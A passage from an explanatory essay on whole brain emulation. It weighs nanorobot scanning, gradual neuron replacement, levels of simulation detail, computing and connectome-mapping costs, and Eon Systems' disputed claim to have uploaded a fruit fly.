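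The chemistry is also difficult. Large molecules probably would not come out in one piece. Working atom by atom avoids that problem and leaves only a handful of common atoms to recognise, but it requires breaking chemical bonds. The fragments may then rearrange themselves or react with their neighbours before the machine has recorded them. A disassembler must also handle whatever it finds, whereas an assembler works with raw materials its designers chose. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that disassembly would probably need much more complex technology than assembly, and noted that nobody had proposed a disassembler in detail. So a general assembler would not lead straight to uploads, although Bostrom's one line suggests it would. It might be able to build a disassembler, but somebody would first have to design one.

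In other respects this is the easiest of the procedures, because nothing in the brain moves and there is no patient to keep alive. However, it destroys the original. So does cutting the brain into thin slices for microscopes, the method Sandberg and Bostrom expected to come first.

### Monitoring a living brain from inside

Instruments would have to enter Ruth's skull to scan her brain in this detail while she was alive. In cats, the pulse moves brain tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres and breathing moves it by up to 950, while the contact area of a typical synapse is less than half a micrometre wide. Of the external methods that Sandberg and Bostrom considered, only magnetic resonance imaging seemed harmless enough, and the random motion of water molecules prevents it from showing anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres.

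In 1999 Freitas outlined ways for nanorobots to detect a neuron's electrical signals without piercing its membrane. In *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (2012), Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas imagined one nanorobot at every synapse, recording each electrical pulse, or "spike", that arrives there. They calculated that about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes reach the brain's synapses every second, and that describing them would take 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, or about 13 bits per spike. Earlier estimates of the brain's processing rate varied from about 10¹¹ to 10²⁹ bits a second, largely because people disagreed about which parts of a neuron do the processing. The 2012 figure covers only electrical signals, and the three assumed that someone could find a way to manufacture the nanorobots.

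Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, used the same data rate, rounded up to 6 × 10¹⁶, in a fuller design. Freitas was again one of the group. They wanted to connect people to the internet, but the machinery would also record a brain. It includes "endoneurobots", which sit inside neurons, "gliabots", which sit inside the brain's supporting cells, or glia, and "synaptobots", which sit beside synapses. Optical fibres carry the data away. Multiplying their counts by their sizes gives the volume of the whole system:

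| Component | Number | Volume of each | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobots, one per neuron | 86 billion | 10 cubic micrometres | 0.9 cm³ |
| Gliabots, one per glial cell | 85 billion | 10 cubic micrometres | 0.8 cm³ |
| Synaptobots, one per synapse | 242 trillion | 0.5 cubic micrometres | 121 cm³ |
| Optical-fibre network | | | 30 cm³ |

A doctor injects the machines into Ruth's blood, which carries them to the capillaries of her brain. There they have to cross the blood-brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most substances out. They might find gaps in it, or squeeze between the cells as white blood cells do. An endoneurobot then enters a neuron and anchors itself at the start of the axon, where most spikes begin. A trillion larger transport robots deliver the synaptobots 24 at a time. Each makes about ten trips, so the average neuron receives 117 loads,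 or 2,800 synaptobots.

Each synaptobot then travels along the neuron's branches to its synapse. Martins and colleagues limit its speed to about a micrometre a second, roughly the pace of the neuron's moving parts, so travelling ten centimetres would take more than a day. Once in place, the synaptobot samples the voltage every tenth of a millisecond through a sensor 15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. It also measures the synapse from inside with a fine probe, because a synapse changes size and shape as it strengthens or weakens. The data go to the endoneurobot, then along the fibres to a computer outside. Ruth's brain keeps working throughout, so any resulting upload would be a second Ruth.

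A compact synaptobot would be about 0.8 micrometres wide, but Sandberg and Bostrom put the finest parts of nerve cells at about 0.05 micrometres. A machine narrow enough to fit through those parts would have to be about 200 micrometres long to keep the same volume. Neurons can stretch a little, and many branches are wider, but a synaptobot of this design does not seem able to reach every synapse from inside the cell.

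### Room, heat and a way out for the data

In *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) worked out the physical limits on recording every neuron in a mouse's brain a thousand times a second. They assumed that the instruments should displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume, a limit they called "a first guess", and should warm the brain by no more than about 2 degrees Celsius. The experiments they cited, with up to 704 electrodes in a monkey, had displaced less than 0.1% of the brain's volume.

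The components in the table add up to 153 cubic centimetres, or 11% of the brain, which is about the volume of the fluid that surrounds and cushions it. Marblestone and colleagues allow that a brain might adapt to more than 1% if the material went in gradually, but adapting to 11% seems unlikely. The fibres alone would exceed 1%, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they might obstruct blood flow if they ran inside the vessels. The endoneurobots would take up less than 0.1%. The design is too big because it puts a machine at every synapse.

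Heat can be checked in the same way. Ruth's brain already gives off about 15 watts. Suppose that her doctors allow the machines to add 2 watts, spread evenly over 1,400 grams of tissue. Blood carries most of the heat away, and a simplified form of the equation that Marblestone and colleagues use gives the rise in temperature as

Δ*T* = *P* / (*ρCf*)

Here *P* is the extra power per gram of brain (0.0014 watts), *ρ* is the density of blood (1.05 grams per cubic centimetre), *C* is its heat capacity (3.9 joules per gram per degree) and *f* is its flow (0.0093 cubic centimetres a second for each gram of brain). The brain would warm by about 0.04 degrees, so 2 watts should be tolerable.

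Two watts of heat would be too much for a single gram of brain tissue. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a half-gram mouse brain could tolerate about 40 milliwatts, or 80 milliwatts per gram, and 2 watts per gram is 25 times that. It would also be unwise to reach this limit throughout a human brain, where the total would be 112 watts, about as much heat as the entire body produces at rest.

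Two watts shared among 86 billion devices gives each one 23 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). An electrode outside a neuron picks up a faint signal, and Marblestone and colleagues calculated that amplifying it takes at least 60 nanowatts, about 2,600 times too much. But an endoneurobot sits inside the neuron, where a spike is a swing of about 100 millivolts, so it could tolerate a hundred times more electrical noise. Because an amplifier's minimum power falls with the square of the noise it can tolerate, the requirement drops to about 6 picowatts. Real amplifiers use six to ten times the minimum, so the power budget would be tight, but one recorder per neuron is at least close to possible.

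Supplying that power should not be hard either. At the efficiency Marblestone and colleagues assume, a light-powered chip ten micrometres square can produce 23 picowatts from less than one watt of light per square metre, which is far below the exposure limits they quote.

With one recorder per synapse, each synaptobot's share of the 2 watts is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, and it has to handle about 228 bits of data a second. The mechanical processors in Freitas's book use 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so a synaptobot using one could perform about 138 operations a second, less than one per bit. Martins and colleagues gave each synaptobot a processor capable of about 100 million operations a second. If all of them ran at full speed with Freitas's efficiency, they would produce 1.5 megawatts inside Ruth's head. Physics permits far more efficient computing than this, but erasing a single bit takes at least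 about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and even at one erased bit per operation the total would be 73 watts. The processors would have to be idle almost all the time, or use a kind of logic that avoids erasing information.

The data also have to leave the brain, and radio is a poor way to do it. To send *R* bits a second over a range of frequencies *B*, a transmitter has to overcome random thermal noise, which requires a power of at least

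*P* = *kTB*(2^(*R*/*B*) − 1)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. The minimum rate for a mouse is about 100 billion bits a second. With a bandwidth of three billion hertz, that takes about a tenth of a watt, already more than a mouse's brain can stand. With one billion hertz it takes some thirty times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. A wider band requires higher frequencies, which brain tissue absorbs. Dividing the work among many small transmitters doesn't help, because they interfere with each other unless they are about a wavelength apart, and at ten billion hertz that is three centimetres. Marblestone and colleagues had more hope for infrared light and ultrasound. Ultrasound at ten million hertz has a wavelength of only 0.15 millimetres, so a large number of transmitters could work side by side.

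The fibres in the 2019 design avoid this problem, and their capacity of 10¹⁸ bits a second is more than enough. The difficulty is sending and storing the data outside the skull. Martins and colleagues mention a transatlantic cable that carries 160 trillion bits a second, and Ruth would need about 345 such cables. In two and a half days, her data would also fill all the world's data centres as they stood in 2018.

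Most of that data would be repetition, though. When a neuron fires, the same spike travels to thousands of synapses, and a synaptobot at each one reports it again. The 2012 paper acknowledges this and treats its data rate as an upper limit. Recording one bit per neuron per millisecond, the standard that Marblestone and colleagues set for the mouse, would produce 8.6 × 10¹³ bits a second for a human, about 1/640 of the 2012 paper's rate. Neurons are also silent most of the time. One that fires five times a second produces about 45 bits of information a second, which would cut the total by another factor of about 20.

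The strengths of the synapses would still be missing, but they don't need constant monitoring. Martins and colleagues assume one synapse for every two micrometres of a neuron's branches, and about two seconds to map a synapse-sized patch of membrane. On those figures, a single roving machine could inspect all of a neuron's 2,800 synapses in about five hours, even if it had to double back along every branch. Such a system would need hundreds of times fewer machines and, if they could get through the narrow branches, might fit within the limits on both heat and volume, unlike the published design.

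### The smallest devices in real brains

Engineers have been working towards much simpler versions of these machines. Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues (2013), in *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience*, predicted that in about five years manufacturers would be able to make chips the size of a cell, less than ten micrometres across, with around 10,000 transistors. Each would have to run on less than ten nanowatts to avoid damaging the tissue. At that limit, 86 billion chips, one for each neuron in a human brain, would use up to 860 watts. They thought getting the data out might be the hardest part.

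Devices of about that size, though much less capable, have now reached a living brain. In *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (2025), Yadav, Lee and colleagues bonded tiny light-powered devices to monocytes, immune cells that gather where tissue is inflamed, and injected them into the veins of mice. The cells carried the devices into an inflamed region of the brain. Near-infrared light from outside then powered the devices, which stimulated the neurons around that region with a precision of 30 micrometres. Marblestone and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that immune cells might deliver microchips in this way, and Martins and colleagues imagined a similar route for their nanorobots.

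The devices are ten micrometres in diameter, according to The Scientist's *Cell-Electronic Hybrid Chips Could Enable Surgery-Free Brain Implants*. They stimulate neurons but do not record from them. MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery* says the researchers are exploring additions, including sensing, and hope to begin clinical trials within three years. A page from the NIH Common Fund, a US government research programme, does not settle whether the method is safe and effective in humans. The page was last reviewed in July 2026.

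Devices that record brain activity take up more room. The magazine Medical Design Briefs describes a Cornell University implant, about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, that has transmitted brain activity from a living animal for more than a year. Alyosha Molnar, who helped lead the work, told Popular Science, in *This brain implant is smaller than a grain of rice*, that as far as the team knows, no smaller implant can both measure electrical activity in the brain and report it wirelessly. The Cornell implant is about 140 times as long as an endoneurobot. If it is as thick as it is wide, 86 billion of them would fill 126 litres, the volume of more than ninety brains.

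Power consumption would have to fall even further. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) cites an implant that senses and stimulates neurons on 1.15 microwatts, about 50,000 times the 23 picowatts that Ruth's doctors could allow each device. All of these implants also stay where the surgeon or the immune cell leaves them, and none can enter a neuron, crawl along its branches or measure the strength of a synapse.

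### Replacing neurons while the brain works

Moravec's robot surgeon of 1988 scans and replaces the brain in one operation. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (Strout, 1994) summarises the steps. The surgeon's manipulator branches repeatedly into billions of nanometre-sized fingers. While the patient is awake, the fingers expose the surface of the brain, close off the blood vessels, and measure the electrical and chemical activity of every cell they touch. A computer uses those measurements to build a simulation that behaves as the cells do. The fingers then remove the cells and connect the simulation to the tissue underneath, which goes on sending and receiving signals as before. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. Strout called the procedure a "neat idea" with complications that "boggle the mind".

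David Ross's 1992 version replaces the surgeon with machines that a doctor injects. Chalmers describes a similar method called "nanotransfer". A tiny device attaches to one neuron and models how it behaves and what it connects to. When the model is good enough, the device replaces the neuron. It may keep the cell's own receptors and outputs while a computer does the processing over a radio link. The device then moves to another neuron, and repeats the process until none of the original ones are left.

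Moravec's surgeon works from the surface inwards, so at any moment the living tissue meets the simulation along a single boundary. With nanotransfer, the replaced neurons may be scattered all over the brain, and almost every living neuron will soon be exchanging signals with some of the replacements. But nanotransfer doesn't require opening the skull, and it can take as long as necessary.

For the machines to replace a brain's 86 billion neurons in 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, they must average about 33,000 a second. With 2,800 synapses per neuron, they must also take over about 93 million connections a second. A single device that replaced one neuron every second would need more than 2,700 years, so about 33,000 such devices would have to work in parallel. The number working at any moment is the replacement rate multiplied by the time each neuron takes. If a device needs an hour to model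 its neuron, about 120 million must work at once, and if it needs a day, nearly three billion.

A day of recording may be much too short. Marblestone and colleagues report that in some brain areas up to 90% of certain types of neuron may be almost silent, firing less than once every ten seconds. Such a neuron would fire fewer than 8,640 times in a day, or about three times for each of its synapses. A device that recorded only these spikes would be unlikely to reveal how strongly each synapse affects the neuron. It would have to measure the small voltage changes between spikes, or inspect the synapses directly. The designers would also need to predict how the neuron would have changed. Ruth's synapses change when she practises, so replacements that behaved perfectly on the day of the exchange but could not change would leave her unable to learn a new piece. Watching a neuron for a day reveals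 very little about how a year of practice would change it, so the designers would need a general theory of how neurons of that type learn.

Heat is less of a problem for replacing neurons than for monitoring them. Each neuron uses about 174 picowatts, which its replacement can use once the neuron is gone. But that is not enough to run a detailed simulation inside the skull. Martins and colleagues (2012) quote Sandberg's estimate of 12 million calculations a second for each neuron. Even if each calculation took only one of Freitas's mechanical operations, the simulation would need about 720 picowatts per neuron, four times what is available. It therefore makes sense to move the calculations outside the skull, as Moravec and Chalmers do.

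Chalmers's suggestion of radio would not work on this scale. Halfway through the month, 43 billion simulated neurons would be exchanging about two trillion bits a second with the living half of the brain, twenty times the rate that makes radio impractical in a mouse. His philosophical argument would be the same with optical fibres. The computer would also have to be nearby. A spike lasts about two milliseconds, but a signal takes about 90 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back. If the living half of Ruth's brain were in London and the simulated half in New York, her thoughts would be badly mistimed.

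Removing neurons also produces waste. 86 billion neurons have a total volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, based on the figure Martins and colleagues give for a typical neuron. If the machines remove the whole cell each time, they have to carry about 40 grams of tissue a day out of the brain without blocking its blood vessels or provoking inflammation.

By the end of the month, none of Ruth's original neurons remain, though she has kept talking to her family throughout. Counting neurons can't show whether her experience continued too. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that anyone would make the first upload this way, because the machines have to scan a living, changing brain while working as part of it. Any technology that could do this could also do the easier job of taking a preserved brain apart. They thought gradual replacement might eventually become the preferred method, and one attraction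 is that it might calm fears about losing consciousness and identity.

### Changing the connections

The same machines could leave Ruth's neurons in place and alter the synapses between them, as the brain does whenever it learns. In their 2019 survey, Martins and colleagues describe how strengthening a synapse can enlarge the tiny spine it sits on by 50% to 200%. Weakening a synapse, they write, shrinks the spine and withdraws receptors, the molecules that detect the incoming chemical. A machine beside the synapse might trigger these changes with the brain's own signals, or move the receptors itself.

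Making the change last would take more work. Neighbouring synapses constantly exchange proteins, and a cell must make new proteins for a change to persist for days. An edit might therefore fade or spread unless the neuron's own chemistry maintained it. To join two neurons that don't touch, the machines would have to grow a new fibre through densely packed tissue.

The main difficulty, though, is knowing what to change. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires knowing how its parts are organised and how they respond to signals, but not why they are organised that way. Drexler's photocopier can likewise copy a page that its owner cannot read. Rewriting a brain requires understanding why it is organised as it is, just as changing an argument on the page requires knowing the language.

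Suppose Ruth wants to be rid of her stage fright. The machines can copy her brain without anyone knowing which synapses are responsible, because they record all of them. To cure her, somebody must find those synapses among 242 trillion and tell them apart from the ones that make her sensibly afraid of traffic and the ones that hold her memory of the concert where the fear began. Some synapses may contribute to all three. Somebody must then work out how strong the synapses responsible for her stage fright should become.

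Trial and error would be impractical. Testing one synapse a second would take nearly eight million years. Changing a single synapse may have no noticeable effect, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ pairs to test. Each test would also change the person whose reactions the experimenters were measuring. The best current devices are far too imprecise to test single synapses. Yadav and colleagues achieved a precision of 30 micrometres, and a cube of mouse cortex that wide contains two or three neurons and about 27,000 synapses.

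Copying the answer from someone else's brain would not work either. Biologists can find the same neuron in different individuals of some small animals, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect that nearly every neuron in a large brain will have to count as unique. If so, a calm violinist's neurons have no exact counterparts in Ruth's brain, and copying his synaptic strengths into hers would be like copying the page numbers from one book's index into another's.

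Restoring an earlier state of the *same* brain is much easier, because the record shows what each synapse should be. Martins and colleagues suggested in 2012 that a stored record of a brain might one day guide its repair after disease or injury. This requires reading and writing synapses accurately, but no theory of what they mean. If Ruth's stage fright were treated this way, she would also lose whatever else the restored synapses had stored since the recording.

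Crude changes don't need a map of this kind. Doctors already treat tremor and depression with electrodes deep in the brain, without knowing what each synapse contributes. Machines spread through a whole brain could presumably shift moods and desires far more powerfully. Someone who didn't care about the side effects could therefore start rewriting people long before anyone could do it well.

The safest way to learn how to edit a brain well would probably be to make an upload first. Experimenters could try an edit on a copy of Ruth, run the copy quickly through several years of concerts, and restore a backup if something went wrong. They could test thousands of edits in parallel and have the machines make only the successful one in Ruth's brain. Failed edits would then damage copies instead of the patient, which is an improvement only if what happens to the copies doesn't matter.

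## What a scan must capture for an emulation to work

In 1989, five years before he proposed taking the brain apart atom by atom, Ralph Merkle described a way to map it without molecular machinery. His technical report, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, proposed automating a method that biologists already used on small pieces of tissue. They hardened the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices, photographed each slice in an electron microscope, and followed every nerve fibre from one picture to the next. Merkle wanted to use many microscopes in parallel and have computers do the tracing. He thought a complete map of the connections in a human brain was only a few decades away.

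That now looks early for humans, but biologists have used the method to make complete wiring maps of fruit-fly brains, and some have turned those maps into running programs. If technicians preserved Ruth's brain well enough, a large enough laboratory could in principle map it the same way, without nanorobots. It would then have to find out whether the map held enough information to emulate her.

### Eleven levels of detail

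A program could imitate Ruth without containing anything like her brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model of Ruth might write in her style, but if her daughter asked about a childhood recital that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. The report calls this kind of program a simulation, because it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal processes. An emulation has to produce its outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. A good emulation of Ruth would therefore remember or forget the recital as she did.

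People disagree about what that level should be. At a workshop that Sandberg and Bostrom's institute held in Oxford in 2007, John Fiala proposed a scale of eleven. The first two treat the brain as a set of modules or regions, which is too coarse to capture much that is particular to Ruth. The others go all the way down to quantum physics, and from level 4 onwards each generally adds to the one before:

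| Level | What the program keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and how they connect |
| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) in each part of a neuron |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
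| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 and 9. Protein complexes | How proteins fit together, and where they are in the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Emulations further down the table need far more data and computing power but less understanding of how the brain works, because physicists know very well how molecules interact, while nobody can write down what a brain region computes.

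Emulation is practical only if there is a level below which the details stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so a program that emulates an old games console can reproduce the bits in the console's memory without simulating the currents in its circuits. The currents affect the game only by setting the bits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, because the smallest eddies can alter the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom called this property "scale separation" and accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked it. They also cited an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. That is evidence against stopping at level 3, where a model may average individual neurons together, but it doesn't show whether single molecules matter.

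In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need detail between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. This is weak evidence, since the participants had come to a workshop on emulating brains and included Merkle, Hanson and Freitas. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual, and that level 6 or lower was probably necessary to capture everything a neuron's chemistry contributes.

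The participants also agreed that images at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough for levels 4 to 6. These images show the shapes of cells and synapses very well. They do not directly show most of the ion channels needed for level 5 or the small molecules needed for level 6, so somebody would have to infer the channels and molecules from the shapes or measure them another way.

### How large a computer

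The cheapest useful model of a neuron is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, which belongs to level 4. It treats the cell as a leaky container of electric charge. If *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *V*₀ its resting value, *I* the current from incoming synapses, *R* the membrane's resistance and *τ* the time the charge takes to leak away, then

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*

When *V* reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and *V* drops back. Simulating one neuron this way takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond, according to figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected. For Ruth's 86 billion neurons, that comes to 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

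A level 5 model also tracks the ion channels, and can take more than a thousand operations per millisecond. It may also have to divide the neuron into compartments, because a long branch can process signals before they reach the cell body. With five compartments, each taking a thousand operations per millisecond, Ruth's neurons would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Some models have hundreds of compartments.

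Simulating her synapses would take even more computation. A typical simulation updates everything ten times per millisecond. If Ruth has 242 trillion synapses, that makes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ synapse updates a second, and at four operations per update, the simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for a human brain, along with one to three petabytes (million billion bytes) of memory. El Capitan, a leading supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory but performs only 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It has enough memory for Ruth's emulation, but even if it never had to wait for data, it would run her at about a sixth of real speed.

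Drexler's sugar-cube computer, at 1.6 × 10²² operations a second, would then have the power of about 1,600 such brains instead of the million in Bostrom's 1998 argument. A more efficient program might make up most of the difference. Many human neurons fire no more than about four times a second, so a program that updated a synapse only when a spike arrived would do 2,500 times less work on synapses. With the simplest neuron models, the total would fall below the 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second that Bostrom's claim allows for each brain. It is harder to save work this way with more detailed models, because their voltages change all the time.

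All these estimates assume that level 4 or a modest version of level 5 is enough. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level. El Capitan could run more than a thousand brains at the lower figure, but a single brain at the upper figure would need more than 500 billion El Capitans. The size of the computer therefore depends mainly on how much biological detail an emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the requirements as still "radically uncertain".

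A big enough computer also can't replace a detailed scan. In 2024 Lu and colleagues published a simulation with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They set its connections from ordinary brain scans, in which the smallest visible block of tissue is three millimetres wide, and then adjusted the model until its activity resembled the activity in those scans. Scans this coarse can't show individual synapses, so the simulation doesn't reproduce those of any particular person.

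### The least that counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues set out five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation". The program must include approximately all the neurons in the brain. An accurate map of the synapses must constrain its connections. It must also represent the diversity of cell types, use neuron models at least as detailed as the single-point kind described above, and have a time resolution fine enough to follow individual spikes.

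These conditions determine only whether something is an emulation, not how faithful it is. They are less demanding than most people would expect, because they do not include learning. A program could meet all five and be unable to remember what happened the day before. The omission may have been deliberate, since hardly any existing model of a whole brain can learn, and a definition that required learning would exclude nearly all of them.

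### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The closest thing to such an emulation is a model of the fruit fly *Drosophila* that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They took a complete map of a female fly's brain, which had taken 33 person-years to check by hand, and modeled each of its more than 127,400 neurons with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The number of synapses between two neurons set how strongly one affects the other. Shiu's group determined whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets from the chemical it releases, which other researchers' software had predicted from the brain images.

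That left one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse, which they made the same everywhere in the brain. They tuned it on the feeding circuit so that when the model's sugar-sensing neurons fired a hundred times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then switched other neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. It also showed that one little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

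This is impressive for a model with a single adjustable number, and it is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about behaviour. But the model leaves out a lot. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. It has no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. It treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals, although in animals they can change how whole circuits respond. It also can't learn, because its synapses never change.

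If a fly's brain has 140,000 neurons, the model includes 91% of them. That is enough to count as the whole brain under the 2025 definition in the original edition, which requires at least 90%, but not in the web edition, which requires 95%. It is also doubtful that the model meets the condition about cell types, because its neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Shiu co-wrote the report and owns shares in Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to upload people.

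Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their network has about 45,000 neurons in 721 repeating columns. The wiring fixed which types of neuron connect, and the group trained the remaining parameters, such as the strength of each type of connection, until the network could estimate motion in clips from an animated film. They did not train it on recordings from flies, yet its neurons developed preferences for direction and brightness that matched those of real ones. The match got worse when they gave the network incorrect wiring or reversed the signs of its synapses, so it depended on the wiring as well as the training. The result also depends on knowing in advance what the circuit is for, and nobody could write such a training target for most of Ruth's brain.

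### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems announced that the company had used the fly model to control a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The 91% appears to come from the 2024 model, which had no body. If so, it measures how often the brain model correctly predicted the effects of switching neurons on and off, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a living one.

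Two days later, the company's engineers gave a more careful account in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). According to that account, the system runs in a 15-millisecond loop. When the virtual fly touches food or collects virtual dust, the program stimulates the matching taste or touch neurons in the brain model. It then steers the fly, sets its speed, or starts grooming based on the activity of a handful of "descending" neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand of these neurons. In the demonstration, the virtual fly finds some food by taste, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

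Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs. Other researchers had already trained these controllers to copy the movements of real flies. Eon's engineers compare their approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. They chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. The visual system is connected but "decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the virtual fly does not get full. The team concluded that the work does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

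The sharpest criticism was an experiment with another virtual animal. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's nervous system, with about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body. The group trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly.

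How far this applies to Eon depends on how the company built its fly, and accounts differ. The Transmitter reports that Eon connected the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Eon describes links set by hand and walking controllers trained by imitation. On either account, the fly's walking is no evidence about the brain model. Its choice of when to groom or eat may be evidence, because that choice depends on signals travelling through the map from the right sensory neurons to the right descending neurons, and a random network would be unlikely to have those paths. Rerunning the demonstration with a scrambled map would settle the question. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested this kind of control.

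Even if the virtual fly moved perfectly, there would be another objection to calling it an "upload", because an upload has to be of a *particular* animal. By Sandberg and Bostrom's test, the emulation should resemble the original brain more than any other, so that somebody who knew the animal could recognise it. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left. The map came from one female fly, but the experiments that tested the model used other flies and looked at behaviour that all flies share. Nobody has shown that the model preserves anything peculiar to her. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the system is not "a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

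### From a poppy seed to a human brain

Andregg mentioned that the map Eon used leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs. Newer maps can help with this. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Its preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), lists 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts the number of synaptic connections at 124 million, in tissue the size of a poppy seed. The researchers cut the tissue into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer.

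About 95% of the fly brain's cells are common to both sexes, so much of what researchers learn from one map should apply to the next, which would help them build a general model of a fly. With the nerve cord included, a future model could also send its commands through the fly's own circuits instead of a few hand-set links, although the muscles would still have to come from another source.

The method becomes much harder to use on larger brains. This table combines figures from both editions of the 2025 report:

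| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest volume mapped to the synapse | Whole brain and nerve cord | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain) | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007%) |
| Images of the whole brain at 10 nanometres | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Computing power to run it | One modern graphics chip | 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | 10¹⁹ operations a second |

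A zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, or a billion terabytes, and the world's digital storage totaled about 16 zettabytes in 2025. One compression method shrinks electron-microscope images up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce Ruth's scan to about 20 exabytes.

The maps of the mouse and human samples are also unfinished. Software has traced the neurons in both, but people have to find and correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or joining two that only touch. By early 2025, they had finished correcting about 1,700 of roughly 120,000 neurons in the mouse sample and 104 of about 16,000 cells in the human one.

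Most of the money goes to this checking. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a finished neuron cost $16,500 in the first map of a worm, completed in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled. Checking the nearby branches of one difficult cell in the cortex takes around 40 hours, or $400 at the $10 an hour that outsourced workers receive.

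One estimate is that checking a whole mouse brain could cost upwards of $1 billion. That allows only $14 for each of its roughly 70 million neurons, which may be less unreasonable than it sounds, because about three-quarters of them are in the cerebellum and most of those are small and simple. The makers of PATHFINDER, an AI system, reported in 2025 that it let people check 84 times as much tissue in the same time, provided the images were good. If that held for every kind of neuron, the cost of checking a difficult one would fall from $400 to about $5, and checking 70 million difficult ones would cost around $330 million.

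At today's cost of $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and even at $5 a neuron it would cost $430 billion. To map Ruth's brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the work would take 30,000 microscopes running in parallel for ten years. At $500,000 to $10 million each, the microscopes would cost $15 billion to $300 billion to buy, and about as much again to maintain for three to five years. Software could plausibly soon take over nearly all of the checking, but it cannot slice tissue, so the cost of the microscopes may be harder to reduce.

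### What the pictures leave out

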